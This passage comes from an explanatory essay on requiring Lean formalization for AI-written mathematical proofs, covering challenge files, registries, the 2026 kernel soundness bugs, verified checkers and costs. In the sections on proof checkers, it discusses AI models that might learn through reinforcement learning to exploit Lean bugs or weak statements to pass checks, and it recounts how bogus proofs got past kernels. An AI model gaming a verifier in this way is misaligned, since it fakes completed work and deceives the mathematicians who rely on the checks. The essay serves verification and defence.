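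Tau Ceti's maintainers plan to earn trust in a similar way. They call AI-written definitions "a priori, untrustworthy" and hope to build confidence in them by proving more theorems that use them and connecting them to other parts of mathematics. AI reviewers also look for mis-stated results and vacuous theorems, following instructions written by people. Testing definitions through further theorems is sensible for concepts that many people use. It is slower to help with a definition that appears in one new paper, because there may be nothing else to connect it to. The tests are also less independent if an AI system writes both the definition and the theorems about it, since the same misunderstanding could affect both.

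An easier test is to have a second AI system translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language, so that a mathematician can compare the result with the original. The project in the lecture notes used OpenAI's Codex for this. This should catch gross errors, such as a missing case. It may miss an odd convention like the value of ζ(1), because a fluent translator would probably write "the Riemann zeta function" without mentioning the convention.

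### Statements fixed in advance

Some of these problems disappear if the person who writes the formal statement is not the person or AI system trying to prove it. This is the purpose of a challenge file. Comparator, a tool from the organization that develops Lean, checks that a proof matches the challenge file and uses only permitted axioms.

The separate file also stops the proof from interfering with the statement. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion that Rute (2025) started among Lean users, Niels Voss pointed out that a single Lean file mixes trusted text, such as theorem statements, with untrusted proofs. Code in the untrusted part can change what the trusted part means, for instance by redefining addition. *Updates* (2026), a post by the developer of SafeVerify, an earlier tool similar to Comparator, recommends keeping theorem statements in a separate folder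 in every autoformalization project. The post notes that many people now formalizing their work are new to Lean and may not know the risks of trusting AI-written code just because it compiles.

For well-known open problems, someone else may already have written the formal statement. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, a public collection of such problems in Lean. The November proof of the Riemann Hypothesis proves the statement that was already in Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed this.

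A formal statement written in advance can still contain a mistake, and Mathlib's early wording of the Riemann Hypothesis was right only by luck. The statement may also need new definitions. In the discussion that Rute started in December 2025, Joseph Myers counted more than 4,000 lines of supporting material that Formal Conjectures used and Mathlib lacked. Yaël Dillies replied that Google DeepMind was paying for work to reduce that number. Myers added that a new definition needs enough basic theorems about it to show that it means what its author intended.

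Few papers prove a conjecture that someone has already put in such a collection. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow said that a famous conjecture can have one agreed formal statement, but thought an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean version of an arbitrary theorem in a preprint says the same thing as the original. Chow suggested setting that case aside for now. A journal that required formalization could not do so, because most of its papers would be of that kind.

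In such a paper, the author normally writes the challenge file, perhaps after finishing the proof. Comparator is still useful because it guarantees that the long file proves the statement in the short file a referee reads. It cannot ensure that the author chose that statement independently of the proof.

### What Palomar checks

Palomar, a registry for Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, is the closest thing to a working system for such papers. Tao (2026), who sits on its scientific advisory board, writes in *Palomar* that a submission needs a short, readable challenge file, a proof of any length, and a description of the result in ordinary language. Comparator checks the proof against the challenge file, and a language model then checks whether the description appears to match that file. The registry accepts work by people, AI systems or both.

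Tao stresses that these checks fall well short of peer review and recommends that a person also review a submission, partly because the language model's verdict can vary from one run to the next and partly because the model reads the authors' own description, which may claim less than their paper does. If the Lean code for the paper on Lech's conjecture were accurately described as a proof of Corollary 5.4, the description would match the challenge file, and an editor would still have to notice that the paper claims more.

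The instructions in Palomar's template for authors also warn that a successful Comparator run does not establish fidelity to a source. A challenge file may import definitions only from Lean itself, Mathlib, Tau Ceti or CSLib (a computer science library), and the registry prominently flags any use of the last two. The proof may depend on anything. This is a good way to keep the part that people must trust small and visible. But an author whose field is missing from all these libraries apparently has to put the definitions in the challenge file, which will then no longer be short.

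According to Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics*, the registry publishes the exact statement, the libraries it uses and the review comments, so anyone can repeat the comparison. The registry seems small so far. An entry registered on 4 December is number 89, while OpenAI's October release alone contained 722 manuscripts.

### Who would have to read the statements

An author would do the first audit, and the little evidence available suggests that it takes a long time. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, from Succinct, a company that works on cryptographic proofs, describes formalizing one of the company's own papers. The formalization took between one and two times as long as writing the paper. Most of that time went on statements and definitions, which the team reviewed over dozens of rounds. They also instructed their AI agents never to change a definition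 or theorem statement without permission. This is one company's account of one paper, but it fits Voss's advice to a newcomer in the Zulip Chat Archive in September 2025, which was to write definitions and statements by hand and use AI only for the proofs.

A journal could not rely on the author's audit alone, since a misunderstanding that led the author to write a bad statement could also keep the author from noticing it. The editors of AFM already treat this proof auditing as part of reviewing a paper. A reviewer needs to know the subject well enough to notice a missing condition and Lean well enough to know that ℕ includes 0. Few referees currently have both skills. In the discussion that Rute started, Elliot Glazer imagined someone refereeing a paper that leaves one technical lemma to Lean, and thought the best advice available was probably to consult a Lean expert.

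Fairly soon, more mathematicians could learn to check formal statements against a paper's claims. Taylor estimates that ten hours of classes were enough to check formalizations of one's own papers, which is encouraging, although checking a stranger's definitions is harder. Where Mathlib already has the definitions, a referee with that training could probably compare a main theorem with its formal statement in about an hour, beyond the time spent reading the paper.

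New definitions would take much longer to audit. Nobody appears to have measured how fast people can do this, but suppose a careful reader manages 100 lines an hour. The 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups would then take 56 hours, about six times as long as editors say it takes to referee a typical paper. Those behind the Hodge conjecture would take more than 100 hours. These are extreme cases, but even 500 lines of new definitions would take five hours. That is at least half the time a referee now spends on a whole paper, and the referee might need help from a Lean expert.

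Referees would not have to recheck definitions if reviewed ones went into a shared library. But mathematicians keep inventing concepts, so journals will keep receiving definitions that nobody has reviewed. Humans would therefore have to do some of the checking for as long as the requirement lasted, unless AI reviewers became reliable enough to replace them. Someone would first have to measure how often AI reviewers miss a wrong formal statement in a research paper.

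## Can the proof checker be trusted?

Even when the formal statement is correct, a machine check is unreliable if the checker can accept an invalid proof. In July 2026, Lean accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem, because of a soundness bug in its kernel. People using AI systems found several more such bugs that summer. Lean's developers have since added much stronger checks, but they protect a journal only if someone runs them.

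### What a reader has to trust

Anyone who relies on a Lean proof must trust Lean's logic and its three standard axioms. If these contradicted each other, anyone could prove any statement in Lean, even if its kernel had no bugs.

A proof can also depend on an extra axiom that its author never typed. Lean can save time on a long calculation by running compiled code and accepting the result, a method called native evaluation. It then adds an axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler for that calculation. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security auditing company Trail of Bits, reports an operation on text for which Lean's logical definition and its compiled code gave different results. The company used the resulting contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a very short file, since anything follows from a contradiction. Lean's editor displayed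 its usual check marks, but anyone who asked for the list of axioms would have seen a warning sign in the form of a fourth entry.

The kernel is a C++ program and can contain mistakes. It also depends on other software, including the compiler that translated it into machine code, the runtime that manages its memory, and GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Lean has required a recent version of GMP since August because bugs in older versions can, in rare cases, cause wrong results, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

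Finally, Lean has to turn an author's files into proofs before the kernel can check them. The files can contain programs, which Lean runs during this build process. Such a program could change how Lean reads the rest of the file or tamper with the computer. On Xena, Buzzard describes building Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

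### Why AI-written proofs are a harder test

For most of Lean's history, people who submitted proofs wanted them to be right. A kernel bug mattered little to them because they were unlikely to trigger it by accident. Other parts of Lean process ordinary code before the kernel does, and they reject most malformed definitions.

In principle, the kernel never relied on that protection. After the Collatz episode, some people suggested restricting the programs that authors can put in Lean files. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, calls this misguided because an attacker could bypass the earlier stages. The kernel has to reject bad input by itself, but few people had tried hard to defeat it.

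Joachim Breitner works on Lean at the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops it. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs that year, and that some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the proof it was asked for.

The second worry comes from how companies train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded. If the reward is for proofs that Lean accepts, a bogus proof that passes is rewarded as much as a real one. A model could learn to exploit a bug in Lean without anyone intending it, just as it can learn to favour weak formal statements. AI-written proofs can also run to millions of lines that nobody reads, so a short exploit could go unnoticed.

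### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly applying a simple rule to any positive whole number eventually gives 1. The rule is to halve the number if it is even, and otherwise to triple it and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof that contained no `sorry` but was really a demonstration of a kernel bug. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kumar used the disproof to help launch a company whose product relies on a different proof checker.

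The bug concerned nested inductive types. An author defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. The type is nested if its definition applies another type to the one being defined, as with a tree whose branches form a list of trees. Lean's kernel translates a nested definition into a simpler one, and in some unusual cases the translation dropped part of the definition before the kernel had checked it.

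Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False`, a statement that has no valid proof, and reported the bug. This showed that the bug had nothing to do with Collatz and could be used to "prove" any theorem. De Moura's team produced a fix within an hour and, after Breitner reviewed it, released a corrected version the same day.

The bogus proof could pass Comparator, which at that time did not run an independent checker by default. It had also passed nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Nanoda performed the check that the official kernel lacked, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developers had since fixed. The proof used an expression that the official kernel never inspected and the old nanoda wrongly accepted. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks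 the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. So it matters that checkers are written separately and kept up to date.

### The other bugs of 2026

The Collatz bug was part of what Breitner describes as a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Researchers working with Claude found seven bugs in Rocq. Lean's release notes are a good record of who found each Lean bug and whether nanoda accepted the resulting bogus proofs.

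| Fix released | Fault in Lean | Who found it | Did nanoda accept the bogus proof? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 July | Missing check in the kernel | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported |
| 28 July | Unchecked part of a nested definition (Collatz) | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Yes, in a version a week old |
| 10 August | Several programming mistakes in the kernel | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with an AI system | No |
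| 21 August | Stored results made later results depend on their order | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | No |
| 21 August | Faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Yes |
| 21 August | Memory error in Lean's runtime | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | No |

Some of these bugs would matter much more to a journal than others. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that the first could be exploited only by a program running in the same process as the kernel, where there are already simpler ways to cheat. It did not affect Comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists several soundness bugs fixed by 10 August and identifies two, including the Collatz bug, that could cause Comparator to accept a false theorem unless the user also ran an independent checker.

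The faulty test for propositions is the most worrying entry because nanoda had the same fault, though Lean's developers believe lean4lean did not. All three bugs fixed on 21 August needed deliberately constructed input, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). They therefore matter for proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI-written ones, but not for someone's own ordinary work.

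### How much a second checker helps

If two checkers each accept a bad proof by accident once in a thousand times, and their faults are independent, both will accept it only once in a million times. This calculation fails if both programs contain the same mistake, or if a person or an AI system searches for a bad proof that both will accept, as the Collatz disproof demonstrated.

Lawrence Paulson, a long-time developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, is sceptical of using independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compares it to towing a spare car in case the first breaks down, and then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel had missed.

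That was on 30 July. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further mistakes Selsam had found, and in August it also rejected two exploits of the bug involving stored results. These are real successes, but in each case people already knew the proof was bogus. The record would be stronger if an independent checker had exposed a false proof that people believed.

Paulson's more basic complaint is that Lean's kernel does too much. Some other proof assistants start from a few simple principles and derive features such as inductive types outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot make the system inconsistent. For anyone who cares most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL4, HOL Light (which Hales used for the Kepler conjecture) or Candle (a version of HOL Light that has itself been proved correct). This is good advice for a new project that needs little existing mathematics.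 But a journal that followed it would lose access to Mathlib, so authors would have to define much more themselves, and people would have more statements to check.

Lean's developers are trying to simplify the kernel. They have also encouraged other people to write checkers, and 36 now appear in a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena.

### Checkers with a proof of their own

Since October, Lean has shipped with a command, `lake check`, that rechecks a finished project. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that the command exports the proofs and runs them through a stripped-down copy of the official kernel, all in a sandbox. The exported file contains definitions and proofs but no programs that could interfere with the checking. A stricter mode, `--paranoid`, adds four other kernels and a variant of the official one that stops if it detects corrupted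 memory.

One of the four is con-leche, which Claude wrote under heavy supervision by Breitner. It comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. The proof interprets Lean's types as sets and the objects of each type as members of its set, and shows that everything con-leche accepts holds under that interpretation. `False` becomes the empty set, so if con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible if the set theory is consistent.

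Before arriving at this design, Breitner asked Claude in July to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. By August it could handle much of Mathlib, but the bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical. Con-leche's proof covers the checking program once, so the program doesn't have to justify each step as it runs. It can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and needs about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

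The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The proof also covers only con-leche's code, so a fault in the compiler or runtime could still make the program misbehave. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler and runtime, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two compilers are very unlikely to have the same fault.

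There is also some circularity, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. In principle, a bug in that kernel could have let through a faulty proof. Claude wrote the proof, so it deserves the same suspicion as other AI-written Lean code. But this would matter only if the proof was wrong in a way that exploited such a bug, and anyone can recheck it with other kernels. A person also has to confirm that the formal statement of consistency means what it should, but only once for all the papers that con-leche checks.

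Lean4lean may soon have a similar proof. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) points out that a checker written in Lean can also be verified in Lean, because the language is designed for proofs as well as programs. Carneiro's verification of lean4lean was unfinished in July and did not yet cover the inductive types that caused the Collatz bug. By December Breitner had heard rumours that an AI system had completed the theory behind it, but nobody had published the result.

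### Whether AI systems will exploit bugs unasked

Breitner reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. He calls the apparent cases he knows of "publicity stunts" in which somebody made an agent look sneaky. His report is valuable evidence because he would probably hear of a genuine case, but he can only report attempts that people noticed, and AI companies do not publish everything that happens in training.

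Max and Thomas, who wrote the LessWrong post, both expect AI systems to find and exploit more bugs. They have bet $256 on a narrower question, whether within a year an AI-written proof that passes Comparator will mislead experts for at least 48 hours. The proof counts only if at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it publicly. The flaw can be a bug or a subtly wrong formal statement.

Max, who has worked in formal methods and security, bets that it will happen because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Max adds that outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI searched for all the bugs it found or discovered some when a model cheated in training. Thomas, who reviews code at the Mathlib Initiative, agrees that models will cheat but doubts that they will fool the experts for long, because exploits tend to be brittle and Lean offers many ways to inspect a suspicious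 proof. For example, Lean immediately rejects the malformed Collatz definition when it is written out as ordinary source code.

They made the bet before a verified Lean kernel existed. Con-leche should make it harder for Max to win through a kernel bug, but it doesn't protect against a misleading statement. Thomas admits he has thought less about that risk.

The disagreement matters less for a journal than it seems. An editor can run the strict checks without deciding whether an author's AI system is likely to cheat, because the checks are automatic and need few resources for a paper of ordinary size.

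### Who checks the checker?

DeMillo and Lipton argue that formal verification cannot end doubt, because every checker depends on software that somebody else has to check. They cite the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that inspecting a program's source code is not enough to trust the program, because the tools that compile it could be compromised. They argue that a mathematician who accepts OpenAI's Lean proofs must trust the language model, its translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel.

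The first item on that list is a mistake, because nobody has to trust the language model's reasoning. The kernel checks the finished proof regardless of how the model found it. The translation matters for the statement and definitions, which people must read anyway. DeMillo and Lipton also attribute nanoda's failure in the Collatz case to "shared architectural blind spots", but de Moura describes two unrelated bugs. That phrase does fit the faulty test for propositions, which nanoda also had.

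No proof checker can be verified without trusting something else. Even someone who runs every available checker has to trust the logic, the sandbox and the hardware, and assume that no single bug affects all the kernels. But a referee's judgement has no firmer foundation, so it is more useful to compare how often each method fails.

Refereeing fails more often than Lean on ordinary mistakes, since even Lamport's small sample contained several published papers with incorrect results. Lean's failure rate is unknown, but the bogus proofs of 2026 came from people looking for bugs, and nobody seems to have reported a false theorem that got into Mathlib or a journal through such a bug. The evidence is thinner for deliberate deception, but a referee with a day to read a paper would have trouble detecting an error that an AI system has hidden on purpose, and verified checkers make such errors much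 harder to hide in a Lean proof.

DeMillo and Lipton's best point is that a referee's mistake affects one paper and those that cite it, while a bug in a kernel that everyone uses could affect any proof. One false theorem in a shared library could also, in principle, be used to prove anything. They call this a "Single Point of Collapse". The danger is real, particularly if AI systems write large libraries that nobody reads and then search them for anything that helps finish a proof.

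Machine-checked proofs are much easier to recheck than proofs checked only by referees. When developers fix a bug in the kernel, they can run the corrected version on every stored proof, and any proof that depended on the bug should fail. Mathematicians cannot do the same for papers approved by a careless referee. A false lemma in a library affects only the theorems whose proofs use it, and Lean can trace which ones do. The greater risk seems to be that nobody keeps the files or reruns the checks.

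### What a journal would have to run

For an AI-written proof, the minimum would be something like this:

1. Build the author's files in a sandbox.
2. Confirm that the theorem matches the challenge file.
3. Confirm that the proof uses only the three standard axioms.
4. Check the exported proof with the official kernel, a separately written kernel and a verified one, all in current versions.
5. Keep the exported proof and check it again after any relevant kernel fix.

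Comparator's strictest mode carries out the first four steps, following the procedure in The Lean Language Reference. The fifth is an addition, but the events of summer 2026 are a good reason to include it. The third step excludes proofs that use native evaluation, because the independent kernels have no access to Lean's compiler. This may be difficult for mathematicians whose proofs need very heavy calculations, and a journal might need a separate rule for such proofs.

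The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November, in 17 million lines of Lean, gives an idea of the work involved. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran that day with the help of Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The files compiled without errors, and the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. The official kernel and lean4lean both accepted every module. Nanoda accepted the exported proof after about 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it too. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official copies. By late evening UTC, only the Comparator run and one further check with the official kernel were unfinished.

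The proof was written for Lean 4.33.1, which still had the fault Trail of Bits had found. This was harmless because the proof did not use native evaluation, as the list of axioms showed.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, and checkers written in several programming languages had accepted it. An ordinary paper will not attract dozens of volunteers, so a journal would need somebody to run the checks as part of their job.

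That person needs to know how to use Lean's tools but does not have to understand the theorem. An author should run the same checks before submitting, but the journal would have to repeat them because an author's report of a successful run is unverified. A technical editor could do this for most papers on an ordinary server, although the largest proofs need far more computing power. Small journals could share a service run by a mathematical society, or accept a record from a registry such as Palomar.

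## What formalization costs and who pays

For most papers, checking a finished Lean proof takes little time or money. Writing the proof and auditing its statement take more. In 2026 AI systems made the writing much cheaper, and formalizing a research paper now typically costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars in computing at list prices, and much less on a subscription. A person still has to audit the statement, which takes longer where Mathlib lacks the definitions. Whether formalization is affordable therefore depends heavily on the field and on who pays for it.

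### How long a formal proof is

The traditional measure of formalization effort is the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the informal one. A newsletter article, Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project*, puts it at 20 to 100 for a typical chalkboard proof formalized in Lean.

Some research papers need much less. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to formalize 20 papers on mathematical optimization. The papers total 411 pages and the Lean code has 110,910 lines, or about 270 lines a page. If a page of mathematics holds 45 lines, the code is on average about six times as long as the papers, with a range of about two to 15 times for single papers. But these counts exclude the library of background results that the researchers built first.

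Without such a library, the factor can be very large. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* gives the length of Andrew Wiles's proof as 129 pages. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude's formal version has about 10.5 million lines, excluding generated boilerplate. The factor is therefore about 1,800, on the same assumption about page length. Much of the difference must be background that Wiles could cite and Claude had to prove.

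### From years to days

Before AI systems could write Lean well, a major formalization took a team years. Hales's Flyspeck project took 11 years. In December 2020 Peter Scholze challenged Lean users to formalize a difficult theorem of his in analytic geometry. Alper (2025) reports in *Embracing AI and Formalization* that a team led by Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz reached the first target within six months and finished within a year and a half. These are calendar times for whole teams, so they only roughly indicate the person-years involved.

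Fermat's Last Theorem is the clearest case of the change. Kevin Buzzard began a community project to formalize it in 2024, with a grant that The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes as lasting five years. In August 2026 Claude formalized the theorem in 11 days. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the statements, checked one another's work on them and proved them, producing 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. The agents adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier one. People sometimes commented on priorities, but wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

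Anthropic reports that the run used about six billion output tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The model was internal and has no list price, but at the $25 per million output tokens that *AIProver* (2026) gives for Claude Opus 5, the output alone would cost $150,000. Companies also charge for input, which includes the files that agents constantly reread. In one large project described below, output made up only about an eighth of the bill. At that ratio, the run would cost over $1 million in total.

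Compiling the result also required more than an ordinary computer. Buzzard writes on Xena that he ran out of memory very quickly and refused to vouch for the proof until it compiled. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Few papers are as hard to formalize as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days using three personal Claude subscriptions.

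### What an ordinary paper costs

The best price data come from researchers who logged their own token use. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) formalized the main theorems of seven papers, five of them from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) formalized papers in economics and computation, many of them Garg's own.

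| Project | Cost at the companies' per-token prices | What the researchers paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soltani Moakhar and colleagues: main theorems of seven papers | $438 to $4,527 each, $13,681 in all | About $1,200 over six months |
| Garg: 13 papers and about five in progress | About $16,400, or roughly $900 each | Nothing, on a donated plan that sells for $200 a month |

Garg estimates that one paper takes a full week's quota of the $200 plan, or about $50. The optimization papers may have cost less than they would at the per-token prices in the table. They took an average of 111 million tokens each, which would cost about $80 a paper at the rate of 72 cents per million tokens calculated from Garg's totals, on top of the cost of the library.

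The figures from Soltani Moakhar and colleagues are too low for a strict requirement because, to save work, they let their system assume results that a paper cites from elsewhere. Only two of the seven formalizations use nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, so a journal that allowed only those axioms would reject the other five.

AI companies sell subscriptions far below their per-token prices. Fountoulakis and colleagues paid $1,200 a month for six subscriptions while building a library for numerical analysis. When they tried paying by the token, one 13-hour run cost about $1,300, and a month at that rate would have cost about $70,000. They warn that access at subscription prices may not last. A journal that required formalization because it costs $50 would be relying on a discount that the companies could end.

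The author's time is harder to price. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) says that formalizing a research paper by hand can take weeks for someone fluent in both the field and Lean. Taylor's experience shows that an AI-assisted author now needs little expertise. He had taken only ten hours of Lean classes, in which he thinks he was probably the worst student, but he and a co-author used a model to formalize two of their papers in Lean within a month. More than a dozen colleagues in their field have since verified papers too.

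Authors still have to make decisions. *PaperFormalizer* describes a system that asks the author whenever a statement is ambiguous or a repair would substantially change a main result. On one of its developers' papers, the system made 94 interpretations explicit and found that five of the seven results did not hold as printed. The developers read each proposed repair and accepted weaker statements. They don't report how long this took, but Succinct's formalization took at least as long as writing the paper.

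Some of that time is well spent. In another paper, 15 of 29 results needed revision, and Soltani Moakhar and colleagues found a gap in a published STOC proof. An author who would otherwise have published a false lemma benefits from formalization, even if no journal asked for it.

### Success rates by field

Paying for computing doesn't guarantee a formal proof. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI models 341 theorems from 24 advanced textbooks, lecture notes and similar sources. The models had to prove each formal statement, with at most $200 of computing per task. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 82%.

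| Source material | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-dimensional statistics | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Tensor categories | 13 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Number theory | 18 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Lie groups and algebras | 18 of 28 | 11 of 28 |
| Algebraic topology | 10 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Elliptic curves | 11 of 27 | 7 of 27 |
| All 24 sources | 281 of 341 | 211 of 341 |

Arnal and colleagues do not think the models specialize by field. Success depended mostly on whether a model could build the definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacked. In Astra's successful proofs, 94% of the working code was this kind of supporting material.

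The nine models used $125,606 of computing, 62% of it on runs that failed. Including the failed runs, the cost was about $74 per success, and each success covered a single textbook theorem whose statement an expert had already written.

These theorems already had proofs, so a model's failure did not mean that the theorem was false. Under a formalization requirement, an author whose model failed could not publish. On these figures, that would happen much more often to someone working on elliptic curves than to a statistician. Newer models should narrow the gap, but until they do, a journal would need an exception for authors who had made a serious attempt at formalization.

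### Costs that come later

A price per paper leaves out the work of building the library that the paper's formalization depends on. Two of Garg's papers each took well over 100,000 lines of Lean, much of it for the underlying probability theory. Four others remain only partly formalized because they need results, such as some in computational complexity, that no library yet has.

A good library reduces the cost of later proofs. Fountoulakis and colleagues had the same AI agent prove 60 statements from research papers with and without access to their library. The agent needed 39% fewer tokens on average when the library contained one substantial result that the proof could use, and 57% fewer when it contained two or more. When the library had nothing useful, searching it raised the token count by about 10%.

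Formalized proofs also need upkeep, because Lean and Mathlib keep changing and code written for one version may not compile with the next. Arnal and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing one version of each for their whole benchmark. A journal that keeps the exported proof avoids it too, but anyone who wants to build on the code has to update it. *Lean Pool* (2026) presents an archive of formalized mathematics that AI systems maintain, which might make updating cheap. Figures for the cost of upkeep are hard to find.

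Updating code is worthwhile only if somebody wants it, and often nobody does. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions, which a group of mathematicians was already formalizing. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) accuses the company of trying to "hijack" the project. It reports that the original team tried to clean up the AI-generated code for the eight-dimensional case, decided this wasn't worth the trouble, threw the code away and started again, still with a lot of help from AI. This is the critics' account, and the company might dispute parts of it. But the team was happy to use AI, so it had good reason to keep code that worked if it could.

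Seven people experienced in formalization wrote that post, and they warn more generally that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all." They would like nearly all of mathematics to be formalized eventually, but they oppose doing it as fast as possible. They fear that people will spend millions of dollars on libraries nobody uses, discourage good research and set the field back by decades.

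They say much the same about Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so a formal proof is valuable only for what mathematicians can do with it. They think Claude's code probably has little ongoing value, and Anthropic concedes that the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. Buzzard, who signed the warning and is continuing his own formalization, had earlier told the company that such code is now robust enough to build on. Both judgements can be true if AI agents can build on the code but mathematicians don't want to.

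The warning concerns known results, so it is a weaker objection to a formalization requirement, which would cover new proofs that may be wrong. Avigad and colleagues accept that the Lean proof mattered for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, since the written argument is mostly incomprehensible. A machine-checked proof can be worth having even if nobody reads its code again. But supporters who defend a requirement on those grounds can't also count on it to produce a useful library. Garg, whose project had reached 986,391 lines by July, calls the project "a form of 'AI Slop'" that is messier than a human project would be.

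### An illustrative comparison of hours

Suppose fully refereeing a paper takes 40 hours, 30 of them spent checking steps. A formalization requirement replaces those 30 hours with an audit of the formal statement. The audit takes 5 hours if Mathlib has the definitions, saving the referee 25 hours, but 60 hours if it doesn't, adding 30.

A referee can't safely skip the audit. Bai and colleagues report that experts compared 494 formal statements from the 20 optimization papers with the originals and found 21 unfaithful, all of which had passed Lean's checks. Those 21 were only 4% of the statements, but they affected seven of the 20 papers.

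Suppose the author spends 10 hours on the formalization and an hour of academic time is worth $50. A $50 share of a subscription then adds the equivalent of one hour to the author's cost, and a $1,000 bill at per-token prices adds 20 hours. These figures are invented, although the two bills are close to Garg's.

| Case | Referee hours saved | Author's cost in hours | Net hours saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
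| Mathlib has the definitions, subscription | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Mathlib has the definitions, per-token prices | 25 | 30 | −5 |
| Mathlib lacks the definitions, subscription | −30 | 11 | −41 |
| As above, but ten papers share one audit of the definitions | 19.5 | 11 | 8.5 |

In the last row, 55 of the 60 audit hours are spent on definitions that ten papers share, so each paper accounts for 5.5 of those hours plus 5 for its own statement. Sharing breaks even at about four papers. If no papers share definitions, a journal whose authors use subscriptions sees a net benefit only if fewer than about a quarter of its papers need new definitions.

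The result depends heavily on how much time the author needs. If the author needs 40 hours instead of 10, even the best case loses 16 hours. An editor might still accept that, because referees are scarce and unpaid while authors benefit from publishing. If an hour of a referee's time counts as two of an author's, the same case gains nine hours.

The most important assumption is the 40 hours. Editors say referees spend eight to ten hours on a paper. If six of those go on checking steps, a five-hour audit saves one hour, and a 60-hour audit takes far longer than the checking it would replace. A requirement would therefore save referees little time on papers they would only have skimmed, so the case for it on those papers has to be that it catches errors they would miss.

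### Who should pay

One reply to complaints about cost is that whoever generated the proof should pay to have it checked. This is convincing for AI companies, which have the models and computing power and choose how many proofs to publish. Anthropic says it has formalized many of Claude's recent results alongside their proofs, and that writing Lean seems to help the model find new ones. A company that releases hundreds of unchecked manuscripts leaves mathematicians to do checking that it could have done more cheaply.

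The reply is less fair to an individual author. Someone who used a model to find a proof evidently has access to one, but formalizing the proof can take far more computing than finding it. The results in OpenAI's October release used an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, while Garg needed a week's quota of a similar plan to formalize a paper. An author could easily have enough computing to find a proof but not to formalize it. Even if the author supplies the Lean code, the referee still has to do the audit.

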